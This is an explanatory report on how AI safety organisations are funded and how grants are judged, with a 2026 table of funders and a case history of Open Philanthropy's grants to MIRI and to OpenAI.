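# How AI safety organisations are funded, which risks they work on, and what they release openly

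## Who funds AI safety organisations, and how a grant is judged

The stated purpose of AI safety organisations includes reducing harm from artificial intelligence. Many are nonprofits funded by donations, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Governments run others, such as the UK AI Security Institute, and the companies that build the most capable models have their own safety teams. Much of the work is alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Much of the rest is evaluations, which test what a model can do or how it behaves. Critics and supporters disagree about whether the money is well directed, how much of it should go to harm AI already causes, and how much of their work these organisations should publish.

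### Two families of concern

Present harms are the damage AI systems already do, such as discrimination, misinformation, fraud and harm to children. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, lasting loss of human control or human extinction. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda developed from a May 2026 conference, AI safety incidents now affect millions of users.

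People often call these near-term and long-term concerns. The labels made some sense when catastrophe looked decades away, but they fit badly now. In November 2026 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of overthrowing governments might arrive within a year if trends continue, though they also might not. Two weeks earlier, *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted a warning from Anthropic's filing to sell shares to the public that the company might "imminently" reach what its own safety policy defines as dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. Anyone who takes such statements at face value would need to consider catastrophic risk in next year's budget. Present harms can also last a long time, since a biased hiring system may stay in use for decades. Present harms and catastrophic risks differ mainly in the kind and size of the damage, and in whether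 it has happened yet.

### What an organisation can release

AI safety organisations decide separately whether to release their research findings, software tools and models. Publishing a finding tells others what the researchers learned, for instance that a certain kind of prompt defeats a model's safeguards. Publishing a tool, such as a program that runs evaluations, lets others do the same work. A tool is open source if its makers publish the code under a licence that allows reuse.

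A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how it behaves. If a developer publishes them, the model has open weights. Anyone can then run or modify it, including by removing its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Strictly, a model is open source only if its developer also publishes the training code and the data, or a full account of them. The risks of releasing weights grow as models become more capable. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* ranks GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the top open-weight model in cyber capabilities, at the level closed models had reached six or seven months earlier.

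Funders sometimes require grantees to release their work openly. For example, the Foresight Institute required grantees in its 2026 call on AI for science and safety to open-source all the work it funded (Manifund, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, 2026).

### The funders in 2026

Manifund is a platform where people post public funding proposals, and its bulletin has the fullest current list of AI safety funders. The table below gives the figures as of 1 November 2026, in millions of dollars.

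| Funder | What it is | 2025 | Expected 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Grantmaking organisation, funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with some funds of its own | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit, also active in animal welfare | 30 | 100 |
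| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | not listed | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Grant process funded by Jaan Tallinn and, from 2026, Moskovitz | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | Platform on which donors fund projects jointly | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | 10 | 20 |
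| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | 0 | 11 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund backed by the German investor Jan Beckers | not listed | about 10 |
| Manifund | Open platform for proposals | 6 | 8 |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund | 1.2 | 4 |
| Total | | about 566 | about 1,852 |

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest funder in both years. It accounts for $409 million of the $566 million in 2025 (about 72%) and $1,000 million of the $1,852 million expected in 2026 (about 54%). Its share is expected to fall even though its own giving more than doubles, because the other funders' combined total rises from $157 million to $852 million.

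That last jump needs some caution, because four rows (the OpenAI Foundation, Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis) account for $650 million of the $852 million, and all four are soft forecasts. Longview took down the page that gave its $200 million target. Macroscopic's figure is a ceiling for everything it funds, including animal welfare. Astralis had mobilised a little over $60 million when it advertised its plan to reach $100 million. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is Manifund's estimate. The Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. If it gave only $130 million, the total would drop to about $1.73 billion and Coefficient Giving's share would rise to about 58%. The bulletin's profile also lists the $1 billion in the top row as money for "catastrophic risks", which may include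 risks other than AI.

Some money is also counted twice. Coefficient Giving has made a $25.6 million grant to BlueDot, which now makes grants itself, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund passes part of its money through Manifund. Manifund judges that such overlaps do not change the overall picture, and the known ones are small. Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, also gives through other funds, which matters more to anyone worried about dependence on one donor. He is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round and was due to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. With those sums added to Coefficient Giving's billion, about 56% of the table's total comes largely from one couple.

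The table omits more money than it double-counts. It leaves out the budgets of public institutes and government research programmes, all of AI companies' spending on their own safety teams, and Nvidia's promise of computing time worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It includes little work on present harms, apart from the OpenAI Foundation's interest in how AI affects young people, and omits most of the foundations that fund such work, including those behind the Humanity AI coalition. The $1.85 billion is therefore best read as private philanthropy aimed mainly at catastrophic risk. Manifund also runs Trace, a database of individual grants, where it warns that an AI assigned most of the cause labels and that some funders' totals are guesses.

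It is also uncertain how long the money will last. Austin Chen (2026), who founded Manifund, suspects in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that the fortunes of Moskovitz and Tallinn, like those of donors who work at AI companies, depend heavily on the price of AI shares. Chen asked colleagues how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude and thought it was too low, if anything. Another suggested that such a crash might matter less than it seems, since money for AI safety would be worth less if AI had stalled.

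### Earlier estimates

Spending on AI safety was very small ten years ago. The Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated it at $1.75 million in 2014, all of it at two institutes, then $3.3 million in 2015 and $6.6 million in 2016. It forecast $10.5 million for 2017, but a later summary gives about $9 million. The estimates covered organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines, and included rough guesses for spending on company researchers, at $300,000 each.

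*How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, estimates that effective altruism donors gave about $40 million to work on AI in 2019. That was 10% of the movement's money, against 44% for global health. Effective altruism, which 80,000 Hours is part of, is a movement that tries to work out where money and labour do the most good. The estimate covers only people and organisations that give as part of the movement. It averages several years of grants from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) because these varied so much from year to year, and 80,000 Hours calls it "extremely rough".

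The definitions differ too much for a growth rate. Still, no plausible correction would close the gap between $40 million and $1.85 billion.

### Company spending and the share of research

There seems to be no reliable public figure for what AI companies spend on safety. R&D World puts Anthropic's research and development spending at $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, but gives no separate figure for safety. That is more than five times what all the funders in the table expect to give in the whole year. If 2% of Anthropic's spending went to safety, that would be $195 million in six months, nearly as much as Longview's twelve-month target. The true share could be much higher or lower. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated staffing and concluded that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

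Lennart Finke's *How much of AI labs' research is safety* (2026) tried to estimate the proportion from publications, using a language model to classify 59 blog posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind by their titles. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic, but a reader pointed out that Finke had missed a separate Anthropic site that carries many of its alignment posts. Another reader raised an objection that seems decisive: companies publish little of the research that makes their leading models more capable, so the proportion cannot be worked out from public documents.

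*How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) reports that safety's share of papers accepted at three large machine-learning conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted from 2019 onward, and a language model assigned each one to a class based on its title and abstract. The safety class includes work on advanced models and on misalignment (systems pursuing goals nobody intended), while fairness and ethics form a separate class, as does reliability.

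Wider or narrower definitions of safety research give different shares. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) also counted work on reliability and found that 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI were relevant, or about 12%. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported an older Georgetown University count of 2% across AI research in general.

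### How a grant is judged

A grantmaker is a person or body that investigates applicants and decides who receives money. Grantmakers in this field commonly begin with the problem and ask about its scale (how much harm is at stake), its tractability (how far extra effort would reduce that harm) and its neglectedness (how little effort it gets already). The three fit together as a product:

good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

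The last factor, neglectedness, falls automatically as funding grows. When the field had $40 million a year, an extra million increased its resources by 2.5%. With $1.85 billion, it increases them by about 0.05%. On these rough totals, neglectedness has shrunk more than fortyfold since 2019, so an extra million does as much good as before only if the other two factors have grown enough to make up for it. They may have, since researchers can now run experiments on highly capable models instead of theorising about them, and the danger may be closer. But someone has to make that case, because they can no longer rely on the argument that hardly anyone funds this work.

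Rachel Sadoff criticises this method in *Artificial Intelligence as an Effective Altruism Cause Area*, noting that 80,000 Hours used these criteria in 2018 to rank AI as more pressing than global health. Sadoff sees this as a bias towards what can be quantified, and a preference for a hypothetical disaster over present suffering that people know how to relieve. The criticism has some merit, because the method multiplies its criteria, so a very large guess for scale can outweigh the rest. 80,000 Hours itself considers it more important to compare specific opportunities with "the bar", the least promising grant that funders would still make, than to settle how much each cause should get.

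Judging a grant requires estimating its counterfactual impact, which is what the grant changes compared with what would have happened without it. A grant changes little for a project that another donor was about to fund, even if the work is good. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives an example. In August 2023 four people, most or all of whom had Manifund budgets to give away at their own discretion, put $143,000 into starting a research group called Timaeus. Timaeus grew and later merged with an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund's giving is "hits-based", meaning it accepts many failures for the sake of a few large successes, and one such success might justify years of small grants. But the case is weaker evidence of counterfactual impact, because the willingness of four people to fund Timaeus suggests it might have found the money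 elsewhere, and because the success so far consists of funding from another donor.

Donors create a version of this problem for each other when two of them like the same project, because each may hold back in the hope that the other pays. Lightcone Commons tries to solve this by letting funders share the cost of projects that several of them want, on the advice of evaluators they choose to trust.

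Another criterion is room for more funding, meaning how much extra money an organisation could use well. Balsa Research, a small policy group, gave an unusually plain answer in its December 2026 appeal, reprinted in *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026). It asked for $650,000, which it said would let it grow about as fast as it thought realistic over the next year. By that account, a second $650,000 would do much less than the first.

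The marginal grant is the next grant a funder would make if it had slightly more money. In an invented example, Group A is excellent and produces ten valuable results a year on a budget of $5 million, or two per million dollars. Group B is new and half as productive, with one result per million. A donor with $500,000 who looks at these records would expect one result from A and half a result from B, and so would lean towards A.

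Suppose, however, that A has already raised its $5 million for next year and can find only one more person worth hiring, who would cost $100,000 and add 0.2 of a result. A banks the other $400,000, and its main funder cuts its next grant by the same amount. Nobody else will fund B. The donor's money now buys 0.2 of a result at A and 0.5 at B, so it achieves more at B even though A is the better organisation.

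The answer can reverse once the donor counts the $400,000 the main funder saved, which it will spend on its own marginal grant. If that grant yields 0.5 results per million, the saved money adds 0.2 and A's total comes to 0.4, still short of B. If it yields more than 0.75 results per million, A comes out ahead. A small donor therefore has to estimate what the large funders would do with slightly more money. When one organisation supplies half of all funding, its marginal grant affects almost every other donor's calculation.

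### Why there is no unit of output

Unlike the results in the example, those in AI safety cannot simply be counted, and they are not all worth the same. A funder of malaria nets can estimate the cost of averting a death and use it to compare charities. Work on catastrophic risk is mainly meant to prevent disasters, and nobody can observe how likely a prevented disaster was or whose work prevented it. Present harms are easier to measure because funders can at least try to count frauds or wrongful refusals, but there is no common measure for comparing a prevented fraud with a fairer hiring decision.

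People can observe intermediate products such as papers, evaluations, tools, trained researchers and laws, but counting them is misleading. Finke said the biggest fault of the company comparison was that it counted every post and paper equally. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* does not score papers on how much they reduce the risk of catastrophe, because language models judged this poorly and human judges sometimes contradicted each other. Its 2,328 safety papers include only nine on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is untrustworthy. That does not show that control is neglected, since much safety work never goes to conferences. Spending is no better a measure. The Center for Effective Altruism observed that a researcher who left a lightly funded nonprofit for OpenAI would cost roughly ten times as much in its figures, regardless of any change in the value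 of their work.

People disagree about whether some outputs are good or bad. One reader replied to Finke that the companies' safety teams do nothing that could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without them because the companies would then be easier to shut down. On that view a company's safety paper has negative value, although it is the kind of work most funders in the table are trying to pay for.

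Grantmakers therefore fall back on judgement, which requires staff. By Manifund's estimates, the thirteen funders have the equivalent of about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, or one for every $13 million they expect to give in 2026, though several also use part-time evaluators. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which announces a public database of funding opportunities, describes a field about to receive billions of dollars without enough grantmakers to spend it well, especially on small projects. The database's founders have an interest in saying so, but their own first funding round, which drew 581 applications for $1 million, partly supports the claim. Reviewers endorsed 91 applications, and 33 projects received grants averaging about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed projects got nothing from that round. Funding them at the same average size would have cost less than $2 million, about a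 thousandth of what the funders in the table expect to give this year.

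## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: funding research that reviewers doubted

In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), although it had just reviewed MIRI's research at length and remained unconvinced of its value. By the end of 2020 it had awarded MIRI about $14 million more.

MIRI is one of the oldest organisations devoted to catastrophic risk from AI. According to a strategy update (MIRI, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence meant greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to the problem now known as alignment. It was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until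 2013.

### Karnofsky's criticism in 2012

People repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute. Holden Karnofsky, one of GiveWell's two directors, wrote on its blog that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off, but that the Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010). He explained why in a long post two years later (Karnofsky, 2012).

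The Institute hoped to make possible a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals match what humans want. Karnofsky imagined that the Institute had a formal argument that its design was safe, and that 100 of the world's most able people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would be irrelevant to AI as it actually developed.

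Karnofsky believed that the Institute had overlooked a safer kind of system, which he called a tool. Google Maps, for example, calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Almost all software could run as a tool, so he expected advanced AI to run as one too, and he worried that the Institute was encouraging people to build agents.

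His criticism of the organisation was just as severe. He found that it had few impressive endorsements and had made little effort to test its abilities against objective results. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22% of that year's budget. He advised donors who cared about human extinction to put their money in a fund for later use, which he thought would do more for the Institute's mission than giving to the Institute.

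Luke Muehlhauser, the Institute's executive director, saw a draft of *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or not yet answered in clear writing. In the comments under the post, he recalled phoning the Institute's advisers after his appointment and hearing from most of them that nobody had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had lacked the ability to run the organisation. He added that it survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving, which is an argument against Karnofsky's advice not to donate. But Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the reforms had cost very little.

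Yudkowsky replied that the mathematics of a safe tool is not much easier to get right than that of a safe agent, even if a tool sounds safer when described in words. A systems administrator in the same thread objected, more practically, that once a program reliably gives good answers, administrators let it act on those answers to save themselves work. The administrator's prediction has held up better than Karnofsky's, since AI companies now sell agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision.

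### What agent foundations tried to do

In 2013 the renamed institute made mathematical research, known as agent foundations, its main work. Standard theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its environment, like a player at a chessboard. A real AI system would be part of the much larger world it reasons about, and would sometimes have to reason about itself. MIRI looked for theories that would still work under those conditions. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* (2018), an outside donor's survey, described this as finding where current models of agents fail and trying to improve them.

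One of the problems was logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every truth of mathematics. But someone who has not calculated a distant digit of pi might sensibly give it a one in ten chance of being a 7. MIRI wanted a general method for assigning such probabilities, because no real computer has time to work out everything that follows from its information. In 2016 its researchers found one, called logical induction. It treats probabilities as prices in a market for bets on mathematical statements, and sets them so that no trader whose strategy is reasonably quick to compute can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum.

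MIRI did not expect engineers to use such results directly. In *2018 Update*, its executive director, Soares (2018), called the aim "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense. His example was infinity, which confused the best mathematicians of 1700 but which students now learn to handle. MIRI thought that nobody could yet state the alignment problem precisely, and that trying to solve it before anyone could was like trying to reach the Moon before Newton.

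### The 2016 review

Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy when it investigated MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy said it asked MIRI for its most noteworthy results from the previous 18 months. It wanted the selection to favour newer staff so it could judge what one more researcher would contribute. MIRI sent four papers and one unpublished result.

| Work | Subject | Reviewers' opinion |
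|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software that reasons reliably about systems like itself | Technically impressive |
| *Optimal Predictors* (draft) | Logical uncertainty | Very mixed |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Logical uncertainty | Not an important result |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Logical uncertainty, where feedback on a prediction may come very late | Not an important result |
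| Logical induction (unpublished) | Logical uncertainty | No outside review |

Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Two of them reviewed each written paper. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student gave outside opinions, though Open Philanthropy could find only one outsider with the right background for the first paper. MIRI had not written up logical induction and asked for confidentiality, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, reviewed it, after an in-person presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

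Open Philanthropy considered how much progress MIRI had made and whether that progress would reduce the risk from AI. The academics helped assess only the progress. Reviewers generally found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The comparison is harsh for an organisation spending about $2 million a year, but it covers only five works, chosen partly to show what newer staff could do.

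The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning, the method behind today's language models. Open Philanthropy called its conclusion about relevance tentative, and some advisers thought a version of this work could be valuable if MIRI pursued it well.

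MIRI could have used $1.5 million a year, enough to hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy turned that down but thought it could defend any figure between nothing and $1.5 million. Several considerations led it to $500,000:

- It did not fully trust its own assessment, since few people were qualified to judge the work. Christiano, who had thought about the problems longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser.
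- MIRI might draw more researchers into the field, and its unusual pessimism might help them notice how standard approaches could fail.
- MIRI had written about the alignment problem in depth as early as 2001, when very few others did, and the advisers and decision-makers thought this deserved some reward.
- Its staff had given the review a great deal of time.

Only the first of these depends on the research being better than it looked. Open Philanthropy also worried that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made mainstream researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, and that its staff had very little practical experience with machine learning.

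The grant was still the largest MIRI had received. In its reply, MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were "generally negative" and called the criticisms reasonable. It mainly argued that the two papers the reviewers had found unimportant led directly to logical induction, a more significant result. MIRI suggested that if reviewers could not foresee this, its explanations might be weak, or the importance of the work might be hard to judge from papers alone. Before the review, MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress.

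### Why the grants grew

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction by a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody of comparable standing who was as enthusiastic. Its advisers' opinions still left it sceptical on balance, but it now saw a more robust case that the research had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

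It may seem odd that one favourable opinion could outweigh so many unfavourable ones, but it can be reasonable if MIRI's prediction about reviewers was right. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 20% chance that some research is valuable. It expects any given reviewer to be unimpressed 80% of the time if the research is valuable and 95% of the time if it is worthless. The two possible reviews then change its estimate as follows:

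after an unimpressed review: (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 17%

after an enthusiastic review: (0.20 × 0.20) / (0.20 × 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05) = 50%

With these invented numbers, a bad review barely changes the estimate, while a good one more than doubles it. A good review is weaker evidence if the funder keeps asking people until it finds someone enthusiastic. With ten independent reviewers, learning that at least one was enthusiastic would raise the estimate only to 36%. Open Philanthropy had consulted about a dozen people by 2017, so it had some reason for caution.

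Open Philanthropy increased its support again in February 2019. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), a committee combined its members' judgements to set the amount, which came to $2,652,500 over two years after an addition that November. While this grant overlapped with the previous one, the two together averaged about $2.6 million a year, well above the $1.5 million that Open Philanthropy had refused in 2016. Yet it said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. In 2016 it had planned a deeper reassessment after two years and listed the improvements it would probably need to see, such as a stronger case for the research that was easier to evaluate. Its short public note on the 2019 grant did not discuss those improvements. It gave a further $7.7 million in 2020 and, at some point, a separate $150,000 for retraining people to work on AI safety.

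### Research that donors could not see

By 2019 outsiders could no longer see most of MIRI's new work. MIRI (2017) had announced that it was exploring new research directions alongside agent foundations. These involved writing software to test its ideas and included a search for an alternative to how developers train neural networks. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them.

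Soares's main worry was that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which makes the results more trustworthy but no faster to compute, so a discovery like that would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it was central to the discovery of machine learning, which can. MIRI could not tell in advance which of the two its own results would resemble. Soares also reported that researchers thought more freely in closed meetings, and that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders.

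The argument is weaker for anyone who shared the reviewers' doubts, because research with little bearing on real AI systems is unlikely to speed up their development. Soares thought that MIRI's insights at the time were not very useful in practice. But he expected the danger to come from later ideas that built on them, and MIRI could not take back anything it had published.

He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get feedback and show donors that the work deserved their money. MIRI had delayed the policy partly because its need for money had been greater before. Open Philanthropy's grants may therefore have made it easier for MIRI to keep its research private.

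Small donors kept giving to MIRI. The fundraiser that MIRI (2018) opened days after the announcement raised $946,981 from 345 people, though it missed its second target of $1.2 million. These donors had to rely on MIRI's earlier work, their opinion of its staff, or Open Philanthropy's judgement, which was mostly based on papers from before the change. Seven years later, under a post by MIRI (2025) about its 2025 fundraiser, a reader asked for at least a rough account of the undisclosed projects and what they had cost. An employee replied that MIRI's reason for not publishing complete lists of its outputs and budget was not the fear of speeding up AI.

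### From research to campaigning

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the mostly private research programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI's older agent foundations research continued on a small scale. MIRI (2024) later concluded that alignment research, both its own and the wider field's, had moved far too slowly to prevent disaster.

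After two years of looking for a better plan, MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The public response to ChatGPT had persuaded MIRI's leaders that ordinary people and politicians took the danger more seriously than they had expected. They still thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but they considered every other plan worse.

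One MIRI staff member disagreed, arguing in a footnote to the strategy update that research remained MIRI's greater strength and that technical work on safety standards would do more to persuade regulators and AI companies than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader objected that perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, which seemed too few to show that the problem was hopeless.

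MIRI's *Financial Statements* show that spending on research fell from $3.25 million in 2024 to $1.76 million in 2025, while spending on outreach rose from $1.76 million to $3.80 million. Total spending in 2025 was $7.66 million. The research figure probably overstates spending on alignment work, since MIRI's budget for 2026 counts most of its policy studies as research.

Much of MIRI's outreach in 2025 went into *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI's policy researchers also drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence, and its chief executive testified to a Canadian House of Commons committee. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of the US Congress said the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI thought it was too early to assess the book's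 effect with confidence.

MIRI planned to spend about $8 million in 2026, with $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research and the rest for operations. It intended to produce less material of its own, do more to help other people raise the alarm, and turn its treaty proposals into specific steps legislators could take.

Large gifts in 2020 and 2021 meant that MIRI did not need a fundraiser for six years. Open Philanthropy had mainly evaluated MIRI as a research group, but its 2020 grant was for general support, so it probably helped pay for MIRI's turn to campaigning. In late 2025, MIRI held a public fundraiser with a goal of $6 million. It raised just over $1.8 million, plus $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It ended the year with net assets of $12.4 million, enough for about a year and a half at its planned rate of spending.

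### What the reviewers could judge

The 2016 reviewers could tell whether a proof was difficult or original, and their low opinion of MIRI's pace has held up reasonably well. MIRI's leaders later said that the whole field, including MIRI, had made little of the progress needed. The advisers also identified when agent foundations would be least useful, and those conditions have largely come about, since the leading AI systems all use deep learning.

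But MIRI never claimed that its theories would make deep learning safe. Soares argued in 2018 that deep learning systems would be too opaque to align in practice, so MIRI wanted different foundations. The two sides could agree that the theory had little to offer existing methods and still disagree about whether to fund it. MIRI's agenda was a poor use of money if researchers can make deep learning safe, and a reasonable attempt that failed if they cannot. Reading the papers more carefully would not have settled whether they can, and the question is still open ten years later.

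The choice of reviewers also mattered a great deal. Christiano may have been optimistic because he understood the problems better than the other advisers did. It is equally possible that he kept thinking about them because he already found the research promising. In a field with agreed standards, a funder could check whose past judgements had proved right, but in 2016 nobody had such a record in alignment.

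A funder in this position can still decide in advance what would make it stop. Open Philanthropy did so in 2016. The weakest part of its record is that it increased its support in 2019 without publicly revisiting those conditions, just as the new research became impossible to inspect. The original review seems well worth its cost, given that about $14 million in grants followed. The funder, now called Coefficient Giving, still makes grants for alignment theory.

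### An exclusive focus on catastrophe

MIRI's narrow purpose helped it at first. Open Philanthropy described it as "shovel-ready" because it worked only on risks from advanced AI and could use more money immediately. MIRI also sustained work on these risks when few others would. Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes AI safety as growing from an obsession of "a few weird transhumanists", including Yudkowsky, into a respectable field with teams at major companies and universities.

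The same focus left MIRI with few ways to tell whether it was succeeding, as Karnofsky complained in 2012. Work on present harms would have given it systems to test and results that outsiders could check, and might have earned it more respect among machine-learning researchers. But it would also have taken time from problems that almost nobody else was studying.

However, MIRI's funding was probably limited more by its theoretical methods and its distance from mainstream machine learning than by its focus on catastrophe. Open Philanthropy made a much larger grant to OpenAI in 2017 out of concern about the same risks. MIRI's focus has also become much less unusual. In 2025, the funders on Manifund's list gave mostly for work on catastrophic risk, and MIRI's spending was little more than 1% of the total they gave.

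## The 2017 grant to OpenAI: money in exchange for influence

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) awarded OpenAI $30 million, sixty times what it had given MIRI the year before. OpenAI was a nonprofit little more than a year old that worked mostly on advancing AI. It would receive $10 million a year for three years as general support, which a grantee can spend as it sees fit. Each instalment was about as large as the Center for Effective Altruism's estimate of total spending on AI safety in 2017.

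As part of the arrangement, Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other director would oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy got no equity, so its influence depended on the board seat and on goodwill.

### The case for a partnership

OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy replied by proposing a partnership. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), Open Philanthropy wrote that a donation would probably do some good by itself, but that the case for this one "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership".

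Open Philanthropy thought that only OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, were clearly among the organisations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed top researchers. It expected such organisations to be essential in making safety research possible and respectable, and in shaping policy once transformative AI looked close. If that happened within 20 years, it thought OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because Open Philanthropy also thought it very hard to plan more than ten years ahead, it preferred building a close relationship, which would help it respond to many possible futures, over betting on one line of research.

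This grant was almost the reverse of the MIRI grant, because a board seat at OpenAI would matter most if deep learning soon produced transformative AI, and MIRI's research had seemed least likely to help in that case. The forecast about OpenAI has held up very well, since the company released ChatGPT five years later and still builds some of the most capable models.

Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week. He expected to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, for analysis of future policy problems, and for good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to learn more about the field and meet its leading researchers.

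### Reservations and personal ties

Open Philanthropy disclosed several doubts. When OpenAI launched, it stressed distributing AI as widely as possible. Open Philanthropy thought this might reduce the risks but might also increase them if preventing accidents or misuse required keeping some breakthroughs secret. OpenAI had since said that it expected to keep some technology private for safety reasons. Open Philanthropy no longer knew of any clear disagreement, but expected that some might come up later.

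Open Philanthropy also said it usually avoided supplying too much of a grantee's budget because the grantee might come to depend on it, and other people might hold it responsible for what the grantee did. It was comfortable with this grant because OpenAI had other large sources of money.

The funder had close personal ties to OpenAI. Amodei and Christiano, two of the technical advisers from the MIRI review, worked at OpenAI and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The funder had relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions to decide which companies mattered. It also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations, and it disclosed the ties on a page that OpenAI's staff reviewed before publication. The disclosure warned readers about a possible bias but did not give them an independent opinion.

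### What the seat cost

The best-known early criticism came a month later from Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. Hoffman argued that OpenAI could not really have wanted the money, because $30 million was only 3% of the $1 billion its backers had pledged. Some people had called the seat cheap for the same reason. In Hoffman's view, OpenAI was getting an endorsement from the most prominent funder of AI safety, and later donors would read the grant as a sign that OpenAI was good for safety. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, which made the endorsement stronger.

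One commenter replied that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it hardly needed the endorsement. Another pointed out that pledged money is not the same as money received. Hoffman answered that, in that case, the grant would enlarge an organisation whose work increased the danger.

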